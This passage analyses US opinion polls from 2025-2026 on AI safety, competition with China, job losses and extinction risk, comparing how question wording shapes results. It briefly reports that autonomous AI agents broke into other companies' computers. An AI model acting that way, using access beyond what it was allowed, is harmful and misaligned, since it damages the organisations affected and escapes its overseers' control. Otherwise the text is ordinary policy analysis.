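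The comparison is rough because the polls used different samples and AP-NORC asked about AI's development in general, so respondents could have been thinking of Chinese AI as well as American. A person could also find the pace alarming and still believe that America shouldn't slow down alone. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who answered the poll, rejected that reasoning, saying she didn't understand why America had to do something just because China was doing it. Other respondents may well have found that reasoning persuasive.

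TechNet drew a policy conclusion from its poll that the figures don't support. It presented concern about foreign competitors alongside the finding that 75% of voters wanted a single national policy on AI, which technology companies generally prefer to separate state laws. But a national policy can be strict, so the 75% could include voters who want Congress to require safety tests for every advanced model, and those voters may also be among the 69% who worry about China. America's New Majority Project found that only a minority supported rapid development, even when its poll raised the prospect of a Chinese lead.

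### When worry about China favors restriction

People who worry about China often want the government to do more about AI. The clearest example is restricting China's access to advanced computer chips, which companies need in huge numbers to train the most powerful models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best chips and would like to sell them to Chinese customers. Someone who simply wanted the government to stay out of the industry's way would allow those sales.

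Few voters would sell China the most advanced AI chips. American Compass explained to voters the arguments for and against selling AI chips to China, then offered a compromise in which America would sell only chips a year or two behind the best. 58% wanted to ban all sales, 33% would sell the older chips, and 9% would sell the most advanced. American Compass wants a total ban, but it presented both sides reasonably, and its question was more balanced than those in most advocacy polls on this subject.

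Support for keeping powerful AI from China is much broader than support for racing it. Among voters who were asked about both, 91% would keep the most advanced chips from China and 50% called winning the race important, so at least 41% would withhold the chips but did not call winning important. Among Democrats, the figures were 88% and 39%, so at least 49% held this combination of views.

The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 1,023 likely voters on June 18, 2026. Each of three bills to tighten control over chip exports had at least 60% support and no more than 15% opposition. Sixty-seven percent of respondents put keeping powerful AI from adversaries ahead of faster innovation, while 21% put innovation first. Republicans and Democrats differed little, with 69% and 66% putting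 security first, but they were 20 points apart when Pew asked about leading the world in AI.

The question's wording helped the cautious option. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026), that option was to protect national security by keeping the technology away from "America's enemies", a harsher word than the "adversaries" in the press release. The question also came after three others about bills to control chip exports. In another question, 64% chose restricting chip sales "when needed" for national security over helping American companies sell more, but a restriction that applies only when needed is hard to oppose.

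Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, published a poll on the same subject in November 2026. Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026) reports support for a pause in Nvidia's chip sales to China as the main finding. The group also reported broad support for government investigations of Nvidia, its chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump. The questions about investigations make the main finding harder to interpret, because a voter could favor the pause out of distrust of Huang or Trump without thinking much about Chinese AI. The poll adds little by itself, but it shows that a group on the left is asking for the same kind of restriction as American Compass on the right.

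These polls may not count against the view that Americans want to win the AI race, because denying China chips is a way of winning. A voter who wants America to race ahead with no rules at home could support every one of these restrictions without contradiction.

American Compass asked people who opposed at least some chip sales to China which argument they found most convincing. Fewer than 1 in 5 chose the argument that America is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead, both among those who wanted a full ban and among those who would sell older chips. The most popular argument was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and that America should do everything it can to deny China the technology.

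That argument combines a fear of AI with a fear of the Chinese Communist Party, and people could choose it for either reason. Those who mainly fear the technology might also want limits on American companies, while those who mainly distrust Beijing might want none. The question was only about what China should be able to buy.

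## The view that jobs and misuse worry people more than either

The public may care less about the argument over AI safety and China than the people having it do. A third interpretation of the polls is that Americans think of AI mainly as something that will take jobs and help criminals, and worry less about extinction or China.

The polls support this view fairly well for competition with China. They are harder to interpret for extinction, because many of them measure which dangers people think are likely, and someone can worry most about a danger they think is unlikely.

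### Where AI ranked among the ways to go extinct

In April 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities polled American adults about AI. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimates from 2,444 responses that 42% of Americans thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of human extinction and 4% thought AI was. AI ranked last of the five causes named, also behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics.

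The 4% includes only Americans whose first choice was AI, not everyone who feared it. The question allowed one answer, so someone who gave nuclear war a 12% chance of ending humanity and AI a 10% chance would have counted only toward the 42% who chose nuclear war. In the same survey, 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought so within 10 years.

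YouGov (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three likely causes in August 2025. Of these, 16% chose AI and 55% chose nuclear war. The larger share for AI doesn't show that fear had grown, because people could choose more causes than in 2023. AI's rank is easier to compare, and it came behind the same four dangers in both years.

Elsey and Moss also asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life. About 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. People who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to worry more, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. Elsey and Moss suggest, as one possibility among several, that people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity, even if they believe both could happen. This is probably the best explanation of why nearer dangers might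 worry people more.

All of this predates the industry's warnings of September 2026.

### Jobs and hackers in autumn 2026

ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13, 2026, and asked how high they considered the risk of several bad outcomes from AI's growth. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% of greater economic inequality. The smallest share, 33%, saw a high risk of extinction.

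Reuters/Ipsos polling that autumn also found that more respondents saw AI as a threat to workers (84%) than said it could get out of control and endanger humankind (62%).

People think AI is more likely to cause job losses than extinction, which is unsurprising because companies have already cut jobs because of it. But that doesn't mean they worry about job losses more. A homeowner might think burglary is more likely than fire and still pay more to insure the house against fire. It is remarkable that a third of the country sees a *high* risk of everyone dying, even if other risks seem more likely.

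Concern also varies by party. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, while 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of inequality. Inequality therefore ranked 26 points ahead of extinction among Democrats but only 12 points ahead among Republicans. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking and of job losses.

Other polls have also found widespread worry about jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported in April that 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the United States, while 21% thought it helped. On privacy, 63% thought AI hurt and 13% thought it helped. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a June poll in which 53% of respondents worried that they or someone in their household could lose a job to AI. The results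 varied little by age, gender or education.

It is less clear whether people expect to lose their *own* jobs. In the August 2025 YouGov survey, 62% of Americans expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, but only 22% of those in work were very or fairly worried about their current job. Among people who weren't retired, 35% were that worried about their future career. More workers told CBS News in September 2026 that AI would make their job easier than harder. People's worry about jobs is partly about others, or about themselves some years from now, and to that extent it resembles the fear of extinction more than this view implies.

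### People who misuse AI and AI that acts alone

In a Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30, 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. These agents carry out tasks without a person directing each step, and several had recently made headlines by breaking into other companies' computers. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about human misuse. CBS News also found that month that more people worried about misuse than about AI acting on its own.

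This is good evidence that people fear misuse more than rogue machines. But both of Quinnipiac's options concerned harm "to humanity", and misuse could in principle kill everyone too. A respondent who imagined a terrorist using AI to design a virus would have chosen human misuse, and so would one who imagined a faked video of a politician. The 52% therefore includes some people who fear extinction caused by human misuse of AI.

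In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Many of those who picked human misuse must therefore have shared that concern. Even if all the 33% who picked autonomous agents were among the 73%, another 40% of Americans were concerned about survival but did not pick agents.

Surveys outside the United States have also found that people who consider AI a major risk are often thinking of more immediate dangers. The insurer Axa and Ipsos surveyed 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries in May and June 2026. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports that AI rose from seventh to second among their concerns, behind climate change. Among those who chose AI as a top risk, 34% cited human rights, bias and the misuse of data as a reason, and 30% cited jobs. The third most common reason was that nobody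 can explain an AI system's decisions.

### Why the share who fear extinction runs from 33% to 73%

The ABC and Quinnipiac polls came out three weeks apart, but their figures for extinction differ by 40 points. Their wording can explain a gap that large, whereas sampling error can't and a sudden change of mind is unlikely. The table also includes Public First's poll for Politico, in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI would destroy humanity. The breakdown comes from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

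| Poll, 2026 | Answer about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News, October | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Public First, September | It will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk | 37% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned that it could threaten human survival | 38% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, autumn | It could get out of control and endanger humankind | 62% |
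| Public First, September | As above, or there is a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | 73% |

Respondents are being asked whether an outcome is possible when a poll uses "could", and whether it is fairly probable when it uses "high risk". "Concerned" is the vaguest of the three terms. In 2023, an earlier YouGov poll found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Elsey and Moss criticized the term that year, pointing out that people might have meant that they thought the outcome probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they felt anxious about it.

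Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was above 10%, according to The Straits Times. Suppose a nurse in Ohio reads this and agrees. She would tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned and tell Reuters/Ipsos that AI could endanger humankind. She might not tell ABC that the risk is high, because reasonable people would disagree about whether a 10% chance of extinction is high.

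Polls also differ in the outcome they ask about. AI could endanger humankind, or threaten its survival, without killing everyone, so questions that use those phrases should get more agreement than questions about "human extinction". Time limits matter too. In 2023, YouGov set no deadline and found that 44% of respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause extinction. Elsey and Moss set a 50-year deadline and found half that share, although their answer scale was also different.

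The polls agree more closely than their headlines suggest. In three of them, 33% to 38% of respondents gave an answer at the stronger end of the scale. Including milder answers, the total is 62% to 73%. The similarity may be partly luck, since the people who would choose "a significant risk" may not be the same people who would choose "very concerned." Still, it seems fair to say that about a third of Americans take the danger very seriously and about another third think it is real but less pressing.

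Because wording matters this much, comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with ABC's 65% doesn't show that Americans fear extinction more than unemployment. Both concerns have to be measured in the same poll, on the same scale. Concern about jobs exceeded concern about extinction by 32 points in the ABC poll, and exceeded concern about AI getting out of control by 22 points in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

### Control, workers and China in the same poll

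The best evidence against this view comes from an AP-NORC (2026) poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Respondents rated the importance of six aims for the government's handling of AI. According to *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*, an article in the Turkish daily Cumhuriyet, 81% rated keeping AI under human control as highly important, while 45% said the same of competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 8 in 10 wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers.

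Control and jobs therefore tied. At least 6 in 10 people must have rated both as highly important, and the poll can't show which of the two they considered more important.

Competing with China came last of the six, at 45%. Limiting environmental harm and growing the economy each had a majority, and promoting innovation had about half, according to the Los Angeles Times. At least 36% of adults rated human control highly and competition with China lower. The 45% is close to the 43% whom Pew Research Center found calling American leadership in AI extremely or very important that June, so neither figure is likely to be a fluke. This view is therefore about right on China, since close to half the country cares a good deal about the competition but more people care about their jobs.

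Pollsters seldom include China when they list AI's effects, and when they do, they usually ask about something other than losing a race. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what effect people expected AI to have in seven areas. Only 5% expected a positive effect on US-China relations, the lowest share for any area, compared with 57% for medical research. ABC News listed American dominance in AI among the technology's possible benefits, and 30% saw a big chance of it. Neither result shows how much people would mind a Chinese lead.

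How strongly the AP-NORC poll shows worry about extinction depends on what people meant by "human control". In its story on the poll, the Associated Press connected the phrase with the risk that powerful models could evade control and hurt humanity. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, made the same connection, bringing up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". But his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

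Control can also mean something more ordinary, as when a patient wants a doctor rather than a program to decide on her treatment, or a soldier wants a person to approve every strike. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) classes 17% of the answers as concerns about controlling AI, after 27% about the erosion of human abilities and connections and 18% about false information. One man whose answer Pew put under control wrote that society would be too slow to regulate the technology. He may have been thinking of extinction, fraud, or almost any other harm that regulation might prevent.

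Of the 57% who rated the risks as high, 17% gave this answer, or about 10% of all adults. That is far below 81%, partly because people naming a single main reason mention only what comes to mind first. Still, the gap suggests that most people endorse control when a pollster brings it up but don't raise it themselves.

In the ABC poll, 81% rated human control of AI as highly important, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Even if everyone in the second group was also in the first, 48% wanted control without thinking extinction very likely. Some of them would have had other reasons, such as the loss of independent decisions, which worried 62% in the same poll. Others may want control because they think it keeps the risk of extinction low.

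The 81% therefore overstates how many people fear extinction, and the 33% probably understates how many want the government to guard against it. The true figure for the latter may be closer to the 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, whose question combined loss of control with danger to humankind. If so, fewer people worry about extinction than about unemployment, but extinction isn't a fringe concern.

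Republicans and Democrats agreed on control and workers. Republicans cared more about growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

### What voters put first

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds or affects their vote. It can be low even when nearly everyone has an opinion, and for AI it was low for most of 2026.

The clearest figures come from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between May 29 and June 3, described in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Twenty-seven percent said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely therefore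 treated AI as a leading issue, compared with 6% of voters in general, so believing in extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters prioritized AI.

One explanation is that many of these voters don't believe extinction is likely the way they believe their rent will go up. They can tell a pollster it is likely because they have heard the idea and find it plausible, without having thought about what it would mean for them.

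Voters may care about AI even if they didn't name it, since the question allowed only two issues. A parent who can't pay the bills may name the cost of living first and still be frightened of AI. Voters may also have seen little point in voting on an issue when neither party seemed to offer anything. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked in October which party people trusted more on 13 topics. On AI, 26% said the Democrats, 19% said the Republicans and 49% said neither. The share saying neither was higher than on any other topic, including corruption in government. AP-NORC found a lower share trusting neither party, 39%, and almost no advantage for either side.

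The June poll also came before the widely followed warnings of September, so AI may have mattered to more voters by the election. Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, expects opinion to move quickly once a danger becomes real. He compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had overturned it.

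By the autumn of 2026, data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, were the most prominent AI issue in many election races. ABC found that 66% of Americans opposed building more of them in the country, and 72%, including 58% of Republicans, opposed one in their own community. President Trump had argued that data centers would help defeat China in the AI race. This argument evidently did not persuade most people, although some opponents may have agreed about China but wanted the data centers built somewhere else.

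According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills blamed on data centers. All three issues affect voters' daily lives, and candidates presumably chose them because they expected them to win votes.

The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer also reported that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. This is the closest thing to evidence that fear of AI itself moved voters, but it is weak. A group's record depends heavily on which candidates it backs, especially in a year when one party wins by wide margins, and a safety group can run advertisements about jobs or children if those work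 better than ones about extinction.

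## How answers change when caution has a stated price

Most Americans favor caution about AI when a poll question mentions no downside, which is consistent with all three views of public opinion. The views differ on how people will answer when the question says that China may get ahead as a result. If the public puts safety first, most people should still choose caution. If it mainly wants America to win, most should switch to opposing it. If it cares mostly about jobs and misuse, many should say they don't know.

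A comfortable majority still favors caution when survey questions mention that it would slow AI development, but results vary more when the stated consequence is a Chinese lead, from a majority for caution to a modest advantage for the other side.

### Safety against innovation

In September 2026, *Trump and AI* asked likely voters the plainest version of the question, whether they prioritized safety or innovation more when it came to AI. Of those voters, 76% chose safety, 12% chose innovation, and 11% weren't sure.

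The one-page document lists no sponsor or polling firm. Its description of the method is almost word for word the one the AI Policy Institute published with a poll that June. The same firm probably ran both polls, and the institute may have paid for both, but that is a guess. Until the sponsor is known, it is safest to treat the 76% as if it came from an advocacy poll.

The question was too short for the sponsor to slant it much. Its main weakness is that voters could choose safety without giving up anything, including an American lead.

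The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). In one question, it told them that some leaders in the executive branch wanted to help American companies innovate quickly and "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials worried about releasing the most advanced models without review. It then asked them to choose between a government that reviewed those models before release and one that avoided new review requirements and helped companies develop AI quickly. 69% chose review, 19% chose speed and 12% weren't sure.

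This question only hints that caution has a downside. Competitors appear in the introduction as a concern of certain leaders, but not in either answer option. Nobody told voters that reviewing models would make America lose its lead. The review option also listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure as dangers that review would catch, and the question followed three others about government testing. The 7-point difference from the September result is barely larger than chance would explain, so the hint may have had no effect.

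In the institute's June poll, voters preferred mandatory guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on building more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. The institute concluded that voters chose mandatory standards "no matter the alternative presented", but it did not present a Chinese lead in AI as an alternative.

Support for the ban depended heavily on the alternative. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% of the same voters picked the ban and 17% opposed it. So at least 42% of likely voters preferred a ban to no regulation but not to guardrails. The description of the ban was nearly the same in both questions, and neither version mentioned a cost.

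### When the price is slower development

In its September 2026 survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Caution therefore had more support when the question included a tradeoff than it did in *Trump and AI*, where no tradeoff was stated.

Part of the reason is that Quinnipiac asked people to support or oppose one policy, and agreeing to one policy is easier than choosing between two attractive aims. But polls that forced a choice and stated the same drawback got similar results. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% favored keeping safety rules. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in the Axios Harris Poll, 77% said businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% preferred rapid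 advancement despite possible errors.

The most likely explanation is that most people don't see slower development as a drawback. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. For them, the possibility that safety standards might slow AI down would be a reason to support the standards.

Quinnipiac's other question about pace, which offered four options for what AI companies in the United States should do, supports this. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. That leaves at most 23% for the other two options and for people with no opinion. If everyone answered both questions, at least 63% of Americans supported the standards and also wanted companies to slow down or stop.

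Far fewer people may have accepted a real sacrifice. While 86% supported the standards, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, so between 9% and 23% supported the standards without wanting a slowdown or a stop.

The 30% who wanted to stop chose a Quinnipiac option that applied only to powerful systems and lasted only until someone could evaluate them. A person might choose it and still happily use today's chatbots, so this result and CBS News's finding in the same month that very few people wanted to stop AI completely can both be true. Quinnipiac's option also didn't mention what Chinese companies would do in the meantime.

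### When the price is a Chinese lead

Public First has asked about China in two polls for Politico, with different results. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) describes the first, from May. Respondents chose between prioritizing safe and well-regulated AI, even if China developed faster, and prioritizing developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even if that meant fewer safeguards.

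Politico divided Trump's 2024 voters into those who belong to his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement and those who don't. Among the non-MAGA voters, 54% chose safety. MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%, so Trump's voters as a whole must have leaned toward safety, whatever the sizes of the two groups.

That is an impressive result for caution, since one would expect these voters to care most about beating China. The question was also fair, because it stated a downside for each option. Still, "China develops faster" is a fairly mild downside, since a country can develop faster and remain behind.

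Only 13% of Trump's voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the White House's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters didn't believe having no regulation was best. But he thought Americans wanted moderate outcomes, saying they "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down".

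According to The Blaze, the 63% in the September poll who saw a real possibility that AI would destroy humanity include 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Forty-eight percent of respondents favored pausing AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know.

But when responsible development meant countries like China taking the lead, 35% of respondents chose it and 43% chose staying at the technological frontier. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that respondents were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind", which is about right. For a simple random sample of 2,064 people, the sampling error on such a lead is about 4 points. If the real error is twice that, an 8-point lead is barely distinguishable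 from a tie.

The two September questions are the best available evidence that support for caution falls when it means letting China take the lead, because the same people answered both. Caution led by 17 points when the question didn't mention China and trailed by 8 when China would take the lead, a swing of 25 points. The cautious option in the first question was a pause, a much more drastic step than "developing responsibly" in the second, so caution should have gained support. Instead, at least 13% of adults backed a pause but did not choose responsible development when it meant a Chinese lead.

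But the questions also differed in other ways. "Staying at the frontier" sounds more appealing than letting development continue despite the risks, and this time speed had no stated downside. So some of the 25 points come from these other differences in wording.

At least 28% of adults saw a real possibility that AI would destroy humanity but did not choose responsible development when it meant China would take the lead. A thoughtful person could give both answers if they believed that advanced AI might kill everyone and that it would be just as likely to do so if a Chinese company built it. American caution would then give them little protection. They might even think the danger greater with China in the lead, if they trusted Chinese companies less to be careful.

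For people like him, the answer depends both on whether they value caution and on whether they think it would work. The 35% may therefore underestimate how many Americans would give up the lead if doing so actually made them safer. A pollster could test this by adding a version of the question in which slowing down is certain to reduce the risk.

More than a third of Americans told Pew Research Center in June 2026 that China was ahead in AI. These respondents may read "even if China takes the lead" as a description of the present, and either disregard it or take it as a reason to hurry.

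### The questions side by side

The table starts with questions in which caution had no stated downside and ends with those in which the downside was a Chinese lead in AI. The result column lists the cautious answer first.

| Poll | What people chose between | Stated price of caution | Unsure or neither | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety or innovation | None | 11% | 76% to 12% |
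| Politico in The Blaze, September 2026 | Pausing AI development or continuing it | None | 22% | 48% to 31% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety review or helping companies develop quickly | None, but the introduction mentions foreign competitors | 12% | 69% to 19% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development or a rapid advance to stay ahead of China and others | None | 1% | 80% to 19% |
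| The Daily Beast, 2025 | Getting AI right or advancing rapidly despite errors | Slower progress | 0% | 77% to 23% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keeping safety rules or developing as quickly as possible | Slower development | 11% | 80% to 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Supporting or opposing safety standards | Slower development | 5% | 86% to 9% |
| Politico, May 2026, Trump voters only | Safe, well-regulated AI or beating China with fewer safeguards | China develops faster | 16% of MAGA voters | MAGA 42% to 42%; others 54% for safety |
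| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules or keeping the lead | Possibly losing the lead to China | Not published | A majority for stricter rules |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Whether limited or strict regulation is the bigger risk | China might become the world leader | 24% | 43% to 33% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Developing responsibly or staying at the frontier | Countries like China take the lead | 22% | 35% to 43% |

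In June 2024, America's New Majority Project (2024) told people that slowing AI development in the United States could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader. It then asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, and 43% chose China becoming the leader, 36% chose rapid AI development and 22% didn't know. The split is almost the same as Politico's in September 2026, and the question belongs near the bottom of the table.

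This question measured only the judgement in the China race argument, because its introduction already stated the prediction. Someone could answer "China" and still favor strict rules at home because she doubted those rules would make America lose the lead.

The AI Policy Institute's June poll contained one question that mentioned competition with China as a drawback of caution. Voters were asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and were told opponents say such agreements could slow progress while China carries on without restrictions. In response, 55% were in favor, 26% were against and 19% weren't sure. The same voters were much more supportive of a bill requiring safety tests before release, favoring it by 71% to 13% when the opponents' case was only that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

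China does not explain all of that difference. The question about standards also included a warning that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies, and many voters dislike international coordination on AI regardless of the argument. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently.

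### What the wording explains

In *Trump and AI*, 76% chose safety, while 35% chose responsible development in Politico's poll. Timing can't explain this 41-point gap, because Public First finished its interviews on September 15, the day the other pollsters started theirs. Sampling error is far too small to explain it, and survey mode doesn't explain it either, since both samples answered online.

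A longer-term shift in opinion also doesn't explain why caution did worse in some of the later polls. Napolitan News Service found that 48% of voters thought AI programs were good for America and 28% thought they were bad in July 2025, but the two sides were tied at 39% by March 2026. If people were growing more suspicious of AI, support for caution should have risen.

Whether a poll offered a "don't know" option explains some of the differences, though not the largest. If Fox News had offered one in December 2025 and it had drawn 22% of voters, all from those favoring caution, caution would still have led by about 58% to 19%. If everyone who chose neither side in Politico's September poll had chosen responsible development, its support would have reached only 57%.

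Sampling all adults instead of only voters affects the results slightly, because people who don't vote are often unsure. On the pause, 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Kamala Harris voters didn't know, compared with 22% of all adults, so the share must have been considerably higher among everyone else. Support for a pause would have been only a few points higher among Trump and Harris voters alone.

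Differences between sponsors don't explain the pattern either. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution, but its 69% is lower than the figures from Gallup, Quinnipiac and Fox News. At the other end of the range, a conservative group and a news organization asked questions that named China, two years apart, and got nearly the same result.

The remaining explanation is the wording, especially whether the question explicitly presented losing the lead to China as a consequence of caution. Fox News mentioned China but let voters assume that America could be careful and stay ahead, an assumption that Politico's September question ruled out.

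Answers also depend on whether the question mentions a downside to speed. In May, Politico told respondents that going faster would mean fewer safeguards, and Trump's voters leaned toward safety. The September question had no such warning, and the public as a whole leaned toward speed, even though it includes Harris's voters, who are more cautious. Public First ran both polls for the same client, so the missing warning plausibly explains much of the difference. Two other differences may also have contributed. The consequence of caution was worse in the September question, losing the lead rather than watching China develop faster, and Trump argued for winning the race on the first day of the September interviews.

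Change Research's majority for stricter rules is harder to fit into this pattern, though its question presented losing the lead only as a possibility, which is easier to accept. The AI Policy Institute's 67% from 2023 doesn't fit easily either, but the drawback in its question was milder.

Napolitan News Service's question probably understates support for moderate rules. Voters had to say whether limited or strict regulation was the bigger risk, so those who wanted something in between had no obvious answer. Some of them may be among the 24% who chose neither.

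### Older people switch sides when China appears

Differences between age groups are a rough sign of whether people took a question to be about China. When the choice is between safety and speed in general, older Americans tend to be more cautious. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, likely voters aged 65 and over chose safety review over speed by 78% to 9%, compared with 55% to 28% among those under 35. The Axios Harris Poll found 91% of baby boomers in favor of getting AI right, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials.

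The order reverses when the alternative is a Chinese lead. America's New Majority Project found that 49% of baby boomers and older people said China becoming the leader was the greater risk, while 31% chose rapid AI development. Among Generation Z, 23% chose China and 53% chose rapid AI development. The reversal between Fox News's December and May polls fits this pattern.

The AI Policy Institute's phrase "foreign competitors" evidently did not have this effect, which is another reason to think that its 69% is weak evidence of opinion about China. The AP-NORC poll is an exception to the pattern. It asked only whether AI was developing too fast, and people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over, according to the Los Angeles Times. Young people may dislike the pace of AI more than older people do and still be more willing to let companies continue developing it.

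### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans are less cautious than Democrats in most of these polls, but the difference is often small. Both groups are much less cautious when the question states a downside to caution. For Politico's poll, the table shows Trump and Harris voters instead of Republicans and Democrats.

| Question | Republicans, caution first | Democrats, caution first |
|---|---|---|
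| Safety or innovation, September 2026 | 73% to 18% | 80% to 10% |
| Safety review or speed, June 2026 | 62% to 23% | 74% to 18% |
| Pausing AI or continuing, September 2026 | 44% to 40% | 58% to 28% |
| Whether rapid AI or a Chinese lead is the greater risk, June 2024 | 35% to 47% | 41% to 37% |

From the top row to the bottom, caution goes from 55 points ahead to 12 points behind among Republicans and from 70 points ahead to 4 points ahead among Democrats, so the drop is about the same in both parties. These figures suggest that fear of China mostly moves the parties in the same direction, although Goddard's headline could easily be read to mean that it drives them apart. They also suggest that Republicans turn against caution first because its lead among them is smaller to begin with.

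This comparison is limited because the China question is two years older than the others. It was asked before Trump returned to office and made AI dominance his policy, and Republicans' views may have hardened since. Politico reported in September 2026 that Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. The pause result is also hard to interpret, because Trump's voters were nearly split on it without any mention of China. They may have found a pause too extreme.

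General unease about AI is less partisan than opinion on what to do about it. CBS News found that optimism or pessimism about AI didn't closely follow party or age, and was more closely related to whether people expected AI to take jobs. In Politico's September poll, 61% of Trump's voters and 72% of Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of each group thought it almost certain. But AP-NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

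Support for caution also depends on who would enforce it. The AI Policy Institute asked voters in June whether they supported government safety testing, and explained that the federal government, which Trump runs, was already working with AI companies to do it. Republicans supported testing by 65% to 18% and Democrats by 56% to 28%. A few questions later, when asked whether to focus on safety review or on speed, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to choose review. The Republicans' 9-point lead on testing could be due to chance, but the 21-point swing between the two questions, in the same sample, is too large for that. The obvious explanation is that some Democrats like safety testing less when they picture the Trump administration doing it.

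In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first and 30% weren't sure. When asked whether they approved of his handling of AI policy, 42% couldn't say. Many Republicans who chose safety that week were therefore not knowingly disagreeing with Trump, and might answer differently after hearing him argue that caution would let China win the AI race.

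## Whether arguments about China or catastrophe change minds

A split-sample experiment can show how many people change their answers after hearing an argument like Trump's or a warning about catastrophe.

Experiments so far suggest that a short text about China or catastrophe changes opinion only a little. A 2024 poll recorded a much larger shift after questions about China, but it had no comparison group.

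### Three texts about an arms race

YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults from June 6 to 14, 2018, for Zhang and Dafoe, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Their paper *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes the survey. They had published its experiment on China in January 2019, in the report chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

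All respondents read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, propaganda and other uses. A random quarter, the comparison group, read nothing else. The others also read one of three short texts.

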